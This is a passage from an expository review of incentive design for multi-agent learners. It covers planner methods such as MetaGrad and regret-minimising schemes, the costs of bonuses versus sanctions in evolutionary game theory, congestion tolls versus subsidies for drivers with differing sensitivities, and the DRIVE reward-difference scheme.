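A planner can also avoid calculating slopes by testing payments on simulated agents, as in *Coordinating the Crowd* (Mguni, Jennings and colleagues, 2019). The planner picks a set of payments, trains simulated learners under them until their behaviour settles, and scores the outcome, minus the cost of the payments. It then repeats the process with another set. Because every trial requires a full round of training, the planner chooses trials using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next trial where the model predicts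 a good or an informative result. The planner applies only the final payments to the real agents.

This planner needs the agents' objectives, or a good approximation of them from data, but not their parameters or step sizes. That requirement is reasonable for commuters, who mostly want to arrive quickly. Mguni and colleagues applied the method to a system of 2,000 agents and to traffic in part of London.

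The theory covers potential games, in which a single function changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy. (This function is unrelated to the potentials used in reward shaping.) In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the number of defectors is such a function, because an agent that switches to defection always gains 1. Finding an equilibrium then means maximising one function, which is much easier than balancing many agents' interests.

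Mguni and colleagues also argue that the equilibria change continuously with the payments, which would make the search easier. But the Prisoner's Dilemma is a potential game, and its equilibrium changes abruptly as the bonus passes 1, so the planner can't always rely on continuity in its search. In games with several equilibria, such as Stag Hunt, the simulated learners may also settle on a different equilibrium from the real agents.

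### Following the agents' learning

Yang and colleagues' method, MetaGrad, is more similar to the look-ahead rule. The agents act, receive their payments and update their policies. They then act again with the updated policies, and the planner measures welfare in this second set of episodes. The planner uses the chain rule to calculate how the payments affected that welfare through the agents' updates. Unlike the look-ahead rule, which extrapolates from the agents' old behaviour, MetaGrad uses data on what they do after learning.

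In Escape Room with five agents, two of whom must pull the lever, the best possible result is about 26. This is the 30 that the three leaving agents get in total, minus the 2 that the lever-pullers lose and the slightly more than 2 that the planner gives in bonuses. MetaGrad reached this value, and also the best value of about 40 with ten agents and five lever-pullers. In a version with two agents, it learned to give a bonus of slightly more than 1 to the one that pulled the lever and nothing to the other.

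The second test was Cleanup, where agents collect apples that grow more slowly as waste builds up. Any agent can clear the waste, but the others can then eat the apples. Under MetaGrad, one agent cleaned in return for bonuses while the other collected, and welfare was high. Under an ordinary reinforcement learning planner, both agents kept competing for the few apples that appeared.

The third test used a simulated economy that Zheng and colleagues had built for a tax planner trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents with different skill levels gather materials, trade them and build houses for income. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally among the agents. It is trained to maximize total income multiplied by a measure of equality. MetaGrad scored higher on this objective than both the ordinary planner and the US federal tax schedule.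 It did so by raising income, though the result was less equal than under the US rates.

The ordinary planner came closer here than in the other two games. Agents in the economy earn something at any tax rate, so the planner always gets some feedback, whereas in Escape Room a bonus of 0.9 has the same effect as no bonus.

One of the tax runs also shows the danger of looking only a short way ahead. MetaGrad updated its payments after each update by the agents. Taxes change equality at once but affect work only after the agents have adapted, so the planner quickly learned that heavy taxes on skilled agents raised its score. The score peaked after about 1,300 episodes. The agents then learned that earning more was no longer worthwhile, and production fell until about episode 8,900. It recovered after the planner changed its rates.

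Like the look-ahead rule, MetaGrad requires the agents' policy parameters and the gradients they follow. Both teams suggest that the planner could instead estimate a model of each agent from its observed actions. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have a reason to hide their inner workings. They left the version of their rule that uses estimated models for future work.

### Two-level optimisation

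More recent work puts more emphasis on guarantees. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (Wei, Han and Fu, 2026) treats the task as two nested optimisation problems. In the inner problem, each agent finds its best policy under the given payments. In the outer problem, the planner chooses the payments that give it the best result, net of their cost, given how the agents respond.

Solving the inner problem again for every possible payment would take too long, so Wei and colleagues let the planner adjust the payments and its prediction of the agents' policies together, under the constraint that no agent could do better by deviating from its predicted policy. They prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small adjustment brings an improvement, but their example shows that such a point can still be a poor solution.

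In this example, one agent goes where the planner wants for a payment of 1, and another does so for a payment of 2. The planner gains 5 if one of them does and 6 if both do. Paying only the first agent is best and leaves the planner with 4. Paying only the second, or both, leaves it with 3. Paying nothing leaves it with 0, but is also a stationary point, because a small payment costs the planner something without changing either agent's behaviour, much like a bonus of 0.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

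The same thing happened in a simulation with two robots on a grid, where the planner paid them to visit goals they liked less. Wei and colleagues ran the algorithm from three starting points, always with initial payments of 2.

| Starting prediction of the robots' policies | Planner's final result |
|---|---|
| Their best responses to the initial payments | 0.07 |
| The policies that suit the planner best | 8.94 |
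| One robot likely to visit a less preferred goal, the other unlikely | 1.75 |

The most realistic starting prediction gave the worst result. This matters less because the planner works by calculation and can try many starting points before it pays anyone. But these calculations require it to know each agent's complete decision problem, including the agent's rewards and how its actions change its state. The method also assumes that the agents don't affect one another, which rules out the three games used here. Finally, it assumes that an agent indifferent between two policies will choose the one the planner prefers. In practice, a planner would have to pay slightly more than the calculated amount to be safe.

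### Learning what the agents want

A planner that doesn't know the agents' preferences can try to infer them from how the agents respond to payments, but the payments that reveal most about the agents are rarely the ones that produce the best behaviour. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization*, measure success by the planner's regret, which is the total squared distance between what the agents did and what the planner wanted them to do. This differs from the learning agent's regret defined earlier.

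Each agent chooses a number x, such as how much electricity to use, and pays a private cost that depends on x. The planner knows that this cost is a polynomial but doesn't know its coefficients, and it adds a charge or a subsidy per unit. In one of the simulations, an agent has the cost x + 0.5x² and the planner wants it to choose 0.5. At x = 0.5, the agent's cost rises by 1.5 per unit, so a subsidy of 1.5 per unit makes 0.5 its best choice. The same calculation gives subsidies of 4.25 and 1.75 for the other two agents. A single rate would have missed the target for at least two of the three.

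To learn the coefficients, the planner sometimes sets random payments and records the responses. The rest of the time, it uses its current estimates to calculate the payment that should produce the desired behaviour. The random periods become rarer as the estimates improve. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that with the best setting, total regret after t rounds grows no faster than t^(2/3) × log t. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, reducing the bound on regret per round tenfold takes a thousand times as many rounds. In simulations with too little randomness in the test payments, regret per round barely fell over the period studied.

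The proof assumes that each agent immediately makes its best choice and that its costs don't depend on what the others do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drop the second assumption in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*. Their agents all affect a shared state, such as pollution in a region spanning several countries, and each agent has its own target for that state. The planner knows how actions change the state, but not what each agent's target is or how much the agent cares about meeting it. Time is divided into seasons. At the start of each season, the planner announces payments equal to its best estimate plus a random disturbance that shrinks over the seasons. The agents then play the resulting equilibrium.

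Zhang and colleagues prove that the average shortfall from the social optimum tends to zero, and that taxes and subsidies balance on average in the long run. The guaranteed speed depends heavily on n, the number of variables that describe the state. With the best setting, the shortfall shrinks roughly as H^(−1/(2n+1)) after H seasons. A tenfold improvement again takes a thousand times as many seasons with one variable, and a hundred thousand times as many with two. Actual progress may be faster than the guarantee, but a planner whose environment takes many variables to describe can't rely on the theorem alone.

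### Agents that don't look back at the planner

In all these methods the planner anticipates the agents, but the agents don't anticipate the planner. The derivation of the look-ahead rule shows where this assumption enters. The agent's update follows the slope ∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Bᵢ), which treats the planner's parameters w as fixed. But the planner will revise w in response to what the agent does. An agent that took this into account would follow a slope with a second term:

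∇ᵢ(Vᵢ + Bᵢ) + (∇ᵢw′) · ∇wBᵢ

Here w′ stands for the planner's next settings, and Bᵢ in the second term is the payment the agent can expect under those settings. The new term measures how much the agent can gain by influencing its future payments. Baumann's agents and those in MetaGrad ignore this term.

Economists usually require a scheme to be incentive compatible, which means that agents have no reason to misrepresent their preferences. Yang and colleagues omit this requirement, arguing that it doesn't generally apply to complex simulations of reinforcement learners, partly because the reward function, including payments, completely describes such an agent's preferences. This argument is reasonable for agents that a researcher trains to maximise their reward under the current payments, but much less convincing for agents that belong to outside owners.

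The later methods make the same assumption in a different form. The simulated learners of Mguni and colleagues settle into an equilibrium for payments that stay fixed while they learn, and the agents of Wei and colleagues respond optimally to payments already set. The assumption matters more in the two regret-based designs, because the planner uses each response to set later payments. In these designs, an agent chooses what is best for it in the current round or season, which reveals its preferences to the planner. The proofs don't cover an agent that accepts a worse result now to mislead the planner.

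## When a bonus is cheaper than a sanction

A planner can make cooperation more attractive by paying for it or by penalising defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either a bonus of 1.1 for cooperating or a sanction of 1.1 for defecting reduces both greed and fear from 1 to −0.1, so an agent that maximises its reward responds to them the same way. But the planner pays the bonus whenever an agent cooperates and applies the sanction whenever one defects, so the costs can be very different.

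Suppose a share p of actions comply. A bonus b then costs the planner b × p per action on average. A sanction f costs f × (1 − p), if the planner spends as much on it as the agent loses. If b and f are equal, the bonus is cheaper only when p is below one half. At 25% compliance, an incentive of 1.1 costs 0.275 per action as a bonus and 0.825 as a sanction. At 95%, it costs 1.045 as a bonus and 0.055 as a sanction. Baumann and colleagues use this comparison to explain why their planner began with bonuses and later relied on sanctions.

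Not every sanction costs the planner money. Excluding an agent from a marketplace may cost the planner business, but a fine brings money in. A planner that cared only about its own budget would therefore prefer fines at any level of cooperation. Most research on combining bonuses and sanctions, however, treats sanctions as an expense.

### Populations that copy success

Much of this research comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members copy those who earn more. In the standard model, the share of cooperators, p, changes in proportion to p(1 − p) times the payoff difference between cooperating and defecting. The members of these populations aren't reinforcement learners, but a gradient learner follows a slope of the same form.

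In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) studied groups of five in which each agent contributes 1 or nothing to a common pool. The pool doubles and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only 0.4 of its contribution and would gain 0.6 by defecting. An institution has a fixed budget for each group, which it divides among the cooperators as bonuses or among the defectors as sanctions. Bonuses are therefore strongest when cooperators are rare, and sanctions when defectors are rare.

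If both tools are equally efficient, the best policy is to switch abruptly from bonuses to sanctions once 50% of the group cooperates. With either tool alone, the institution needs a budget of 0.6 per group member to reach full cooperation from any starting point. According to the model's equations, switching reduces this to about 0.31. When a single defector appears in a population of 10,000 cooperators, restoring full cooperation costs between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much with bonuses as with sanctions.

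The institution needs to know how common cooperation is. Duong, Durbac and Han (2022), in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, assume that it can count the cooperators and always use the cheaper tool. If one unit of spending delivers u units of bonus or v units of sanction, sanctions become cheaper than bonuses when the share of cooperators, p, rises above u/(u + v). If sanctions deliver 1.5 times as much as bonuses, the institution should therefore switch to sanctions at 40% cooperation.

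This mixed policy never costs more than either tool alone, because both tools change behaviour equally and the institution always picks the cheaper one. For example, suppose a population of 100 starts equally often near full defection and near full cooperation, and its members almost always copy whoever earns more. If the tools are equally efficient and the incentive is large enough to make cooperation earn more than defection, the formulas imply that bonuses alone cost about 4.5 times as much as the mixed policy, and sanctions alone about 3.7 times as much.

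The cost also depends on the game. In simulations from *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (Duong, Durbac and Han, 2025), the total cost of bonuses in Chicken rose steadily with their size. When agents were strongly inclined to copy success, the total cost of sanctions sometimes fell as the sanctions got larger.

### Choosing one tool for the whole transition

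A planner that can't switch has to consider how long cooperation will stay below or above one half. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, calculated the cost of moving a population from an initial cooperation level p₀ to a target of 1 − δ, where δ is the share of defection the planner will tolerate. They count the square of the planner's spending at each moment. Apart from a common factor, the total is

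bonuses: p₀ + δ − 1 + ln((1 − p₀)/δ)

sanctions: p₀ + δ − 1 + ln((1 − δ)/p₀)

Sanctions are cheaper than bonuses whenever the starting level of cooperation, p₀, is greater than δ, the gap between the target and full cooperation. With a target of 99%, sanctions are cheaper from any starting level above 1%. This is because cooperation grows along an S-shaped curve that is symmetric around one half. A population that goes from 25% to 99% spends most of that time above one half, when most of its members receive bonuses.

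The table gives these totals for a target of 99%, and adds a planner that switches at one half under the same assumptions.

| Initial cooperation | Bonuses only | Sanctions only | Switching at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.39 |
| 25% | 3.6 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

An earlier study of public goods, *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* (2019), found sanctions cheaper than bonuses from almost all starting points. This doesn't contradict the one-half rule, which compares costs at a given moment rather than over a whole transition.

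### Counting the agents' losses

The policy that costs the planner least isn't necessarily best for the agents. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) add up the agents' payoffs, including bonuses and sanctions, and subtract the planner's spending. By this measure, a bonus that reaches the agent in full has no net cost, because the agent gains what the planner spends. A sanction counts twice, once as the planner's spending and once as the agent's loss.

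Bonuses therefore usually do better. In a population of 100, when the two tools are equally efficient, bonuses do at least as well as sanctions with the same effect on behaviour if at least 9% of what the planner spends reaches the agents. Sanctions can do better if they are much more efficient. When a sanction delivers 0.6 per unit spent, a bonus must deliver at least 0.31 to be guaranteed to match it. In one example the bonus delivered only 0.3, and sanctions did better over a range of intermediate amounts.

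This comparison assumes that the planner uses only one tool throughout and that nobody receives what a defector loses. If the sanction is a fine that the planner keeps, the second assumption fails and the fine is just a transfer.

The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* cites two meta-analyses in which both rewards and penalties increased people's cooperation, but individual studies disagree about which works better. Chen and colleagues note that participants in experiments typically move from rewarding to punishing as contributions fall, whereas the best policy in their model does so as contributions rise.

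### What sanctions require

Agents have a reason to prove that they complied and to hide that they defected. If the planner detects only a quarter of defections in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a sanction has to exceed 4 for its expected value to exceed 1. An agent can earn at most 4 in a round, so the planner can collect such a sanction only if the agent has savings, has left a deposit or depends on something the planner controls.

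Supporting agents that already punish or reward others can improve enforcement. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) simulated a population on a grid in which some agents punish defectors and others reward cooperators. Funding the punishers produced more cooperation than funding the rewarders. Paying ordinary cooperators as well did not increase cooperation further.

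Sanctions are also harder to use if agents can leave. With a sanction of 1.1, two defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma get −0.1 each instead of 1. If they can get 0 elsewhere, they may leave before they learn to cooperate. With a bonus for cooperating, two defectors would still get 1 each, so they wouldn't have this reason to leave.

However, the option to leave can also help. According to *The evolution of cooperation through institutional incentives and optional participation* (2013), it can allow penalties to bring about full cooperation where they would otherwise do so only from favourable starting points. A planner that needs agents to stay could reward them for accepting the rules. In *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021), an institution spent part of its budget on rewarding agents for joining an agreement and the rest on enforcing it. This generally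 improved cooperation, more so when the institution enforced the agreement with punishments than with rewards.

### What bonuses attract

Every newcomer who complies adds to the total paid in bonuses but would require no spending under sanctions. Some may join only for the bonus. With a bonus of 1.1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates gets at least 1.1 even if its partner always defects, so any agent that would get less elsewhere gains by joining.

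The danger is greater if the planner rewards the agent before it does anything useful. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) models agents that can commit to a game and still drop out. Under a flexible rule, some agents committed, claimed the institution's reward and left without playing. This behaviour became dominant when rewards were low and commitment costs were moderate. A stricter rule sustained cooperation more reliably.

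### Using fines to pay for bonuses

A planner without a budget of its own can combine the two tools. Suppose it wants a total difference of D between the treatment of cooperators and defectors, so that b + f = D. The fines must also cover the bonuses, so bp = f(1 − p). In a large population, the solution is

f = pD and b = (1 − p)D

With D = 1.1 and 25% cooperation, the planner fines each defector 0.275 and pays each cooperator 0.825. At 95% cooperation, the fine is 1.045 and the bonus is 0.055. Balancing the budget is enough to shift the planner gradually from bonuses to fines as cooperation rises. With two agents, it can transfer money only when one cooperates and the other defects, as in the redistribution experiments by Baumann and colleagues.

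A scheme can also charge everyone the same fee and use the money for incentives. Chen and colleagues found that the fee did not change behaviour in their model, because agents pay it whatever they do. Charging everyone 1.1 and refunding it to cooperators has exactly the same effect as fining defectors 1.1. Calling the payment a refund may make it more popular, but agents that can leave will still compare the whole scheme with their alternatives.

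### Subsidies and tolls

In the earlier traffic example, one road takes an hour and the other takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. A toll equivalent to x hours on the second road splits drivers evenly between the two. The city could achieve the same split by instead paying drivers the equivalent of half an hour to take the one-hour road, which would then feel like a half-hour trip.

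*The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) proves that if all drivers respond alike, the best subsidy does at least as well as the best toll when both are capped at the same percentage of each road's travel time. The proof uses the fact that multiplying the perceived cost of every road by the same number doesn't change anyone's choice. With the toll, the two roads feel like 2x hours and one hour. Halving both gives x hours and half an hour, which is what drivers perceive with the subsidy.

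In this example, the toll has to equal 100% of the travel time on its road, while the subsidy is only 50% of the travel time on the other road. *Carrots or Sticks?* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes subsidies as requiring smaller transactions. Here the subsidy is smaller only as a percentage of travel time, because half the drivers pay or receive the equivalent of half an hour under either scheme.

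Subsidies can still have a useful advantage over tolls if such a limit applies. On networks where travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time without incentives can be up to 33% above the optimum. With a limit of 25%, the best tolls reduce this maximum excess to 16% and the best subsidies reduce it to 12.5%. With a limit of 50%, subsidies eliminate the excess, while tolls can still leave almost 7%.

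The result changes if the city doesn't know how much drivers care about money. Suppose it designs both schemes for a sensitivity of 1, but all drivers turn out to care half as much or twice as much. The average trip on the two roads is then as follows.

| Drivers' sensitivity to money | With the toll | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46.7 minutes | 48.8 minutes |
| 1 | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
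| 2 | 46.7 minutes | 60 minutes |

At a sensitivity of 2, the subsidy attracts everyone to the one-hour road. The toll does better partly because it falls as drivers leave the congested road. A flat toll of half an hour would do as badly as the subsidy. A subsidy that shrank as the one-hour road filled up could match the variable toll, but the city would have to design it specifically for these two roads.

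Ferguson and colleagues also tested a larger network with two groups of drivers, with sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. Total travel time was about 4% above the optimum with tolls, 32% with subsidies, and 46% with neither.

Very high tolls can make differences in sensitivity almost irrelevant. Suppose the city charges the equivalent of 19x hours on the congested road and 9 hours on the other. The tolls then far outweigh travel time, and a driver's sensitivity multiplies both tolls equally. Whether that sensitivity is 0.5 or 2, the average trip stays within a few seconds of 45 minutes. Ferguson and colleagues prove that large enough tolls can achieve this in general, but that no subsidy based only on each road's own travel time can, however large.

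But these tolls charge every driver at least nine hours' worth of money for a trip of an hour or less, so they work only if drivers have no alternative. Ferguson and colleagues mention that tolls may need a limit to keep people from abandoning the network. With a limit of 40% on parallel roads with linear travel times, subsidies give the better worst-case guarantee until the most sensitive driver responds about six times as strongly as the least sensitive one, and tolls give the better guarantee above that ratio.

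## Whether agents respond alike to the same bonus

Oesterle's first objection concerns comparability of response, the assumption that the same bonus changes different agents' behaviour to about the same degree. To test whether a planner needs it, suppose an agent gives up c of its own reward by cooperating and values each unit of the planner's bonus as much as w units of its own reward. It cooperates if the bonus b satisfies

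w × b > c, or b > c/w

An agent's threshold is the ratio c/w, and agents respond alike if their thresholds are about equal. Thresholds may differ because some agents lose more by cooperating or care less about the planner's currency, but the reason doesn't matter for setting a bonus.

In this example, agents A, B and C each lose 1 by cooperating, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A values a unit of bonus at 2, B at 1 and C at 0.5, so their thresholds are 0.5, 1 and 2. The table leaves out the tiny amount above its threshold that an agent needs to prefer cooperating.

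| Scheme | A receives | B receives | C receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate bonus for each agent | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| One bonus, sized for C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| One bonus, sized for B | 1 | 1 | Nothing (C defects) | 2 |

If all three had a threshold of 1, giving each the same bonus of 1 would get them all to cooperate for a total of 3, and no agent would receive more than it needed. Comparability is therefore sufficient for governing with one bonus, but it isn't necessary, because the planner can also get full cooperation by tailoring the bonuses or by giving A and B more than they need.

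A uniform bonus that gets every agent to cooperate must be large enough for the least responsive one, so the others can receive far more than they need. With 99 agents like B and one like C, tailored bonuses total 101 and uniform bonuses total 200. A planner might therefore prefer to let C defect. Tailoring avoids the excess, but it requires the planner to know each agent's threshold and gives agents a reason to feign a weak response.

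A sanction of slightly more than 2 for defecting largely avoids this expense, because nobody has to pay it once all three agents cooperate.

Both remedies work because the planner wants every agent to do the same thing, so an incentive that is stronger than necessary does no harm. A city that wants drivers to spread out over several roads has to avoid making an incentive too strong.

### One toll for different drivers

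In the earlier example, one road takes an hour and a second takes x hours when a share x of drivers use it, so an even split is best. Suppose the second road has a fixed toll, worth half an hour to a driver whose sensitivity to money is 1. The toll produces an even split if all drivers have that sensitivity, but if all have a sensitivity of 2, no one uses the second road.

Now suppose half the drivers have a sensitivity of 0.5 and half have a sensitivity of 2. With an even split, the tolled road feels like 45 minutes to the less sensitive drivers and 90 minutes to the others. The less sensitive drivers stay, the others take the one-hour road, and traffic is optimal. Any toll between 15 minutes and an hour would produce this split. Identical drivers with a sensitivity of 1 would require a fixed toll of exactly 30 minutes, so in this case the differences between drivers make the toll easier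 to set.

*Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2002) proved a general version of this result. On any network where all drivers share an origin and a destination, one toll per road can produce the traffic pattern with the least total travel time, as long as every driver cares about money at least a little. Earlier schemes for mixed populations charged different drivers different tolls on the same road, so the city had to know each driver's type. *Edge Pricing of Multicommodity Networks for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Karakostas and Kolliopoulos, 2004) extended the result to many origins and destinations.

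Cole and colleagues start their proof from the best traffic pattern. They define a rule that raises the toll on each road with more traffic than in that pattern and lowers it on each road with less, up to a fixed maximum. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that this rule leaves at least one set of tolls unchanged. With those tolls, if the maximum is high enough, every road must carry exactly as much traffic as in the best pattern. Otherwise some drivers would be paying the maximum toll while toll-free roads had room.

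This argument proves only that the tolls exist. The city can compute them efficiently if there are finitely many types of driver and each additional driver adds at least as much to travel time as the one before. It needs to know how many drivers of each type there are, but not the type of any particular driver.

Drivers who ignore tolls are an exception, though a small number of them does little harm. If 60% of drivers in the two-road example ignore tolls, at least 60% stay on the second road, and the best possible average travel time is 45.6 minutes instead of 45. If 90% ignore them, it is 54.6 minutes.

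Cole and colleagues show that in many settings, even with identical drivers, the tolls can cost drivers far more than the travel time does. Another drawback is that the fastest routes go to the drivers who mind paying least.

A city that doesn't know how drivers value their time can try to infer it. A research brief from METRANS, a Californian transport research consortium, describes changing the price of each route in proportion to its previous traffic and estimating the value of time from how drivers respond. The researchers tried this with people who chose routes on a computer screen.

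### Oesterle's traffic experiment

Delta-tolling sets tolls without any information about drivers. Sharon, Levin and colleagues (2017), in *Network-wide Adaptive Tolling for Connected and Automated vehicles*, designed it to work from observed travel times and two tuning parameters. At each step, the planner updates the toll τ on a road as follows:

new τ = R × d × (current travel time − travel time when empty) + (1 − R) × old τ

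R controls how quickly the toll responds, and d describes how steeply travel time rises with traffic. Suppose a road takes 2 steps to cross when empty but now takes 5, with d = 1, R = 0.1 and an old toll of 1. The delay is 3 steps, so the new toll is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. If the road stays this congested, the toll approaches 3.

This limit is the delay that one more driver causes all the others. Suppose travel time is ℓ(f) = ℓ₀ + h(f/k)^d, where f is the number of drivers on the road, k is its capacity, and ℓ₀ and h are constants. One more driver slows each of the others by the slope of this function, so the total delay is

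f × ℓ′(f) = d × h(f/k)^d = d × (ℓ(f) − ℓ₀)

Economists call a toll of this size a marginal-cost toll. If all drivers have a sensitivity of 1, it leads to the optimal traffic pattern.

Oesterle compared delta-tolling with closing roads. The simulated drivers valued a unit of toll at 0, 1, 2 or 5 steps of travel time, so some ignored tolls. At each junction, a driver took the route with the lowest sum of travel time and weighted tolls. The drivers were not reinforcement learners, so the experiment tests different responses to tolls but not different ways of learning from them.

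The first network was a random graph with 59 nodes. Oesterle searched for a graph on which closing a single road would help, without considering how well tolls would work on it. In ten runs, tolls and road closures each reduced average travel time by about 3%. With tolls, however, drivers who valued money more had longer trips. Travel time rose by 0.74 steps per unit of value placed on money, so drivers who valued money at 5 took about 3.7 steps longer than those who ignored tolls, on trips that averaged between 16 and 18 steps. With road closures or no intervention, the difference was practically zero. On two smaller random graphs, the increase under tolls was just over 0.5 steps per unit.

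The other networks generalise Braess's paradox, in which closing a road speeds up traffic. In Oesterle's smallest example, drivers take a fast connecting road that leads them onto roads that slow down as they fill up. The trip takes 17 steps with the connection open and 15 with it closed. Oesterle combined such structures so that the best closures depend on where drivers are going, and tested 21 pairs of origins and destinations with five runs each. Tolls and closures both shortened trips, closures by a few percentage points more. With tolls, drivers who cared more about money had the longer trips for some pairs and the shorter trips for others.

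The comparison on these networks favours closures, because Oesterle used closures already known to be optimal, while delta-tolling used only current travel times. Delta-tolling also can't charge for a road whose travel time doesn't depend on traffic, and in Braess's paradox that is the road that should close. It can only discourage drivers from using that road by charging for the roads around it.

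When Oesterle counted the tolls as a cost to drivers, much of the benefit on the Braess networks disappeared. The tolls are revenue that the planner could return to the drivers, although Oesterle describes them as money the planner has to invest.

Tolls reduced average travel time even though drivers differed widely and some didn't respond at all, so the results don't support the claim that the method needs comparability to work. But the tolls didn't treat drivers equally. The work of Cole and colleagues implies that some sorting is to be expected whenever a single toll applies to different drivers. This sorting is a serious objection if drivers care about money because they are poor, and a weaker one if they simply have time to spare.

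### When tolls make traffic worse

Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, constructed a network on which tolls do harm, so Oesterle's networks can't establish that tolls are safe for mixed populations in general. Their network has two main routes, each with one link whose travel time equals the amount of traffic on it and one whose travel time is always 1. A connection that takes no time lets drivers use both congestible links instead, and a separate bypass always takes 3.

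Two units of traffic enter the network. Without tolls, one unit takes each main route and everyone's trip takes 2, for a total of 4. Suppose the city charges marginal-cost tolls. Half the drivers ignore them and half have a sensitivity of 1. In one equilibrium, the drivers who ignore tolls use both congestible links, with a travel time of 2, and the others take the bypass, with a travel time of 3, so the total rises to 5.

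Brown and Marden prove that the problem extends to other types of toll. Suppose a city computes each road's toll only from that road's own travel times and traffic, and drivers' sensitivities can be arbitrarily close to zero. Then any such method that improves the worst case over all networks must make traffic worse on some network. The theorem doesn't apply to a planner who uses information about the whole network.

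If the routes are parallel and share no roads, the city can rule out harm by sizing marginal-cost tolls for the most sensitive drivers. Suppose the alternative to the congestible road takes two hours instead of one. All drivers then use the congestible road and their trips take an hour, which is already optimal. With a toll of x hours, where x is the share of drivers on that road, and a sensitivity of 2, a third of them switch to the two-hour road and the average trip rises to 66.7 minutes. If the city halves the toll to account for that sensitivity, all drivers stay on the congestible road and the average remains an hour.

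The opposite rule applies to a bonus in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the planner has to size for the least responsive agent. Setting tolls cautiously can also lengthen travel times. On the original pair of roads, if all drivers have a sensitivity of 0.5, the average is 50.4 minutes with the halved toll and 46.7 minutes with the full toll.

Ferguson and colleagues describe a compromise for parallel roads that all carry some traffic when there are no tolls and whose travel times rise linearly with traffic. The city divides the marginal-cost toll by the square root of the product of the lowest and highest sensitivities, which minimises the worst-case shortfall from the optimum. For sensitivities between 0.5 and 2, the divisor is 1, so the full toll is best.

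Equal sensitivities also don't guarantee good results when each driver is large enough to affect traffic noticeably. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) proves that marginal-cost tolls can leave total travel time at up to three times the optimum, even when travel times rise linearly with traffic. In an example with two drivers, the worst equilibrium is worse with the tolls than without them.

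### Rewards that change scale

A learning agent's response to the same bonus can also change over time. Suppose agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma get a bonus of 1.1 for cooperating, and all their own rewards then double. Greed and fear without the bonus rise from 1 to 2. The bonus now lowers them only to 0.9, so the agents go back to defecting. Adding 10 to every own reward would change neither greed nor fear.

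In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in schemes where agents reward and penalise one another without an outside planner. A fixed incentive faces the same difficulty there. In an earlier scheme called MATE, agents exchange tokens with a fixed value x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, the tokens reduce greed to 1 − 3x and fear to 1 − x, so cooperation needs x to be just over 1. If the agents' own rewards grow fivefold, x must exceed 5.

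Normalising rewards doesn't solve this problem. Many learning algorithms rescale an agent's returns to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so multiplying every reward by 5 has no effect on learning. But Altmann and colleagues point out that the dilemma remains, because defecting still yields a higher reward than cooperating after rescaling. Rescaling also can't restore a bonus that has become too small. With doubled rewards and a bonus of 1.1, cooperating yields 0.9 less than defecting, and dividing all rewards by the same positive number can't change which is larger.

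A developer could instead normalise each agent's own rewards before adding the bonus. This can fail too, because when both agents always defect, their rewards don't vary and there is no spread to rescale. An outside planner usually has no access to these rewards.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, a scheme that replaces fixed incentives with differences between the agents' rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. With two agents, the first agent adds the difference to the reward it sent, and the neighbour subtracts the difference from its own reward.

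Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator and gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The cooperator then transfers 0 − 4 = −4 to the defector, which leaves the defector with 0 and the cooperator with 4. Mutual cooperation still gives each agent 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. With these transfers, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. If all rewards double, the transfers double too, and cooperation remains the better choice.

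Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest, where twelve agents collect apples that stop growing back if the agents pick them all. They ran each experiment 20 times. During training, the agents' own rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2% of it, increased in large steps, or fluctuated. DRIVE was largely unaffected, except for brief drops in cooperation when the fluctuating rewards came close to zero. MATE, with tokens worth 1, coped only with the steady growth in Harvest. In some other cases, it led to less cooperation than no incentives. LIO, in which agents learn what incentives to give one another, withstood the changes only in the four-agent Coin Game.

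This solves only part of the comparability problem, because the proof and the experiments apply the same change to every agent's rewards. Suppose one agent's rewards are ten times as large as its partner's because its owner uses a smaller unit. When both cooperate, they get 30 and 3. The first agent reports its 30, the partner replies with the difference, 3 − 30 = −27, and the first agent loses 27 for cooperating. DRIVE also depends on agents reporting their rewards and the differences truthfully.

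### Learning thresholds by paying agents

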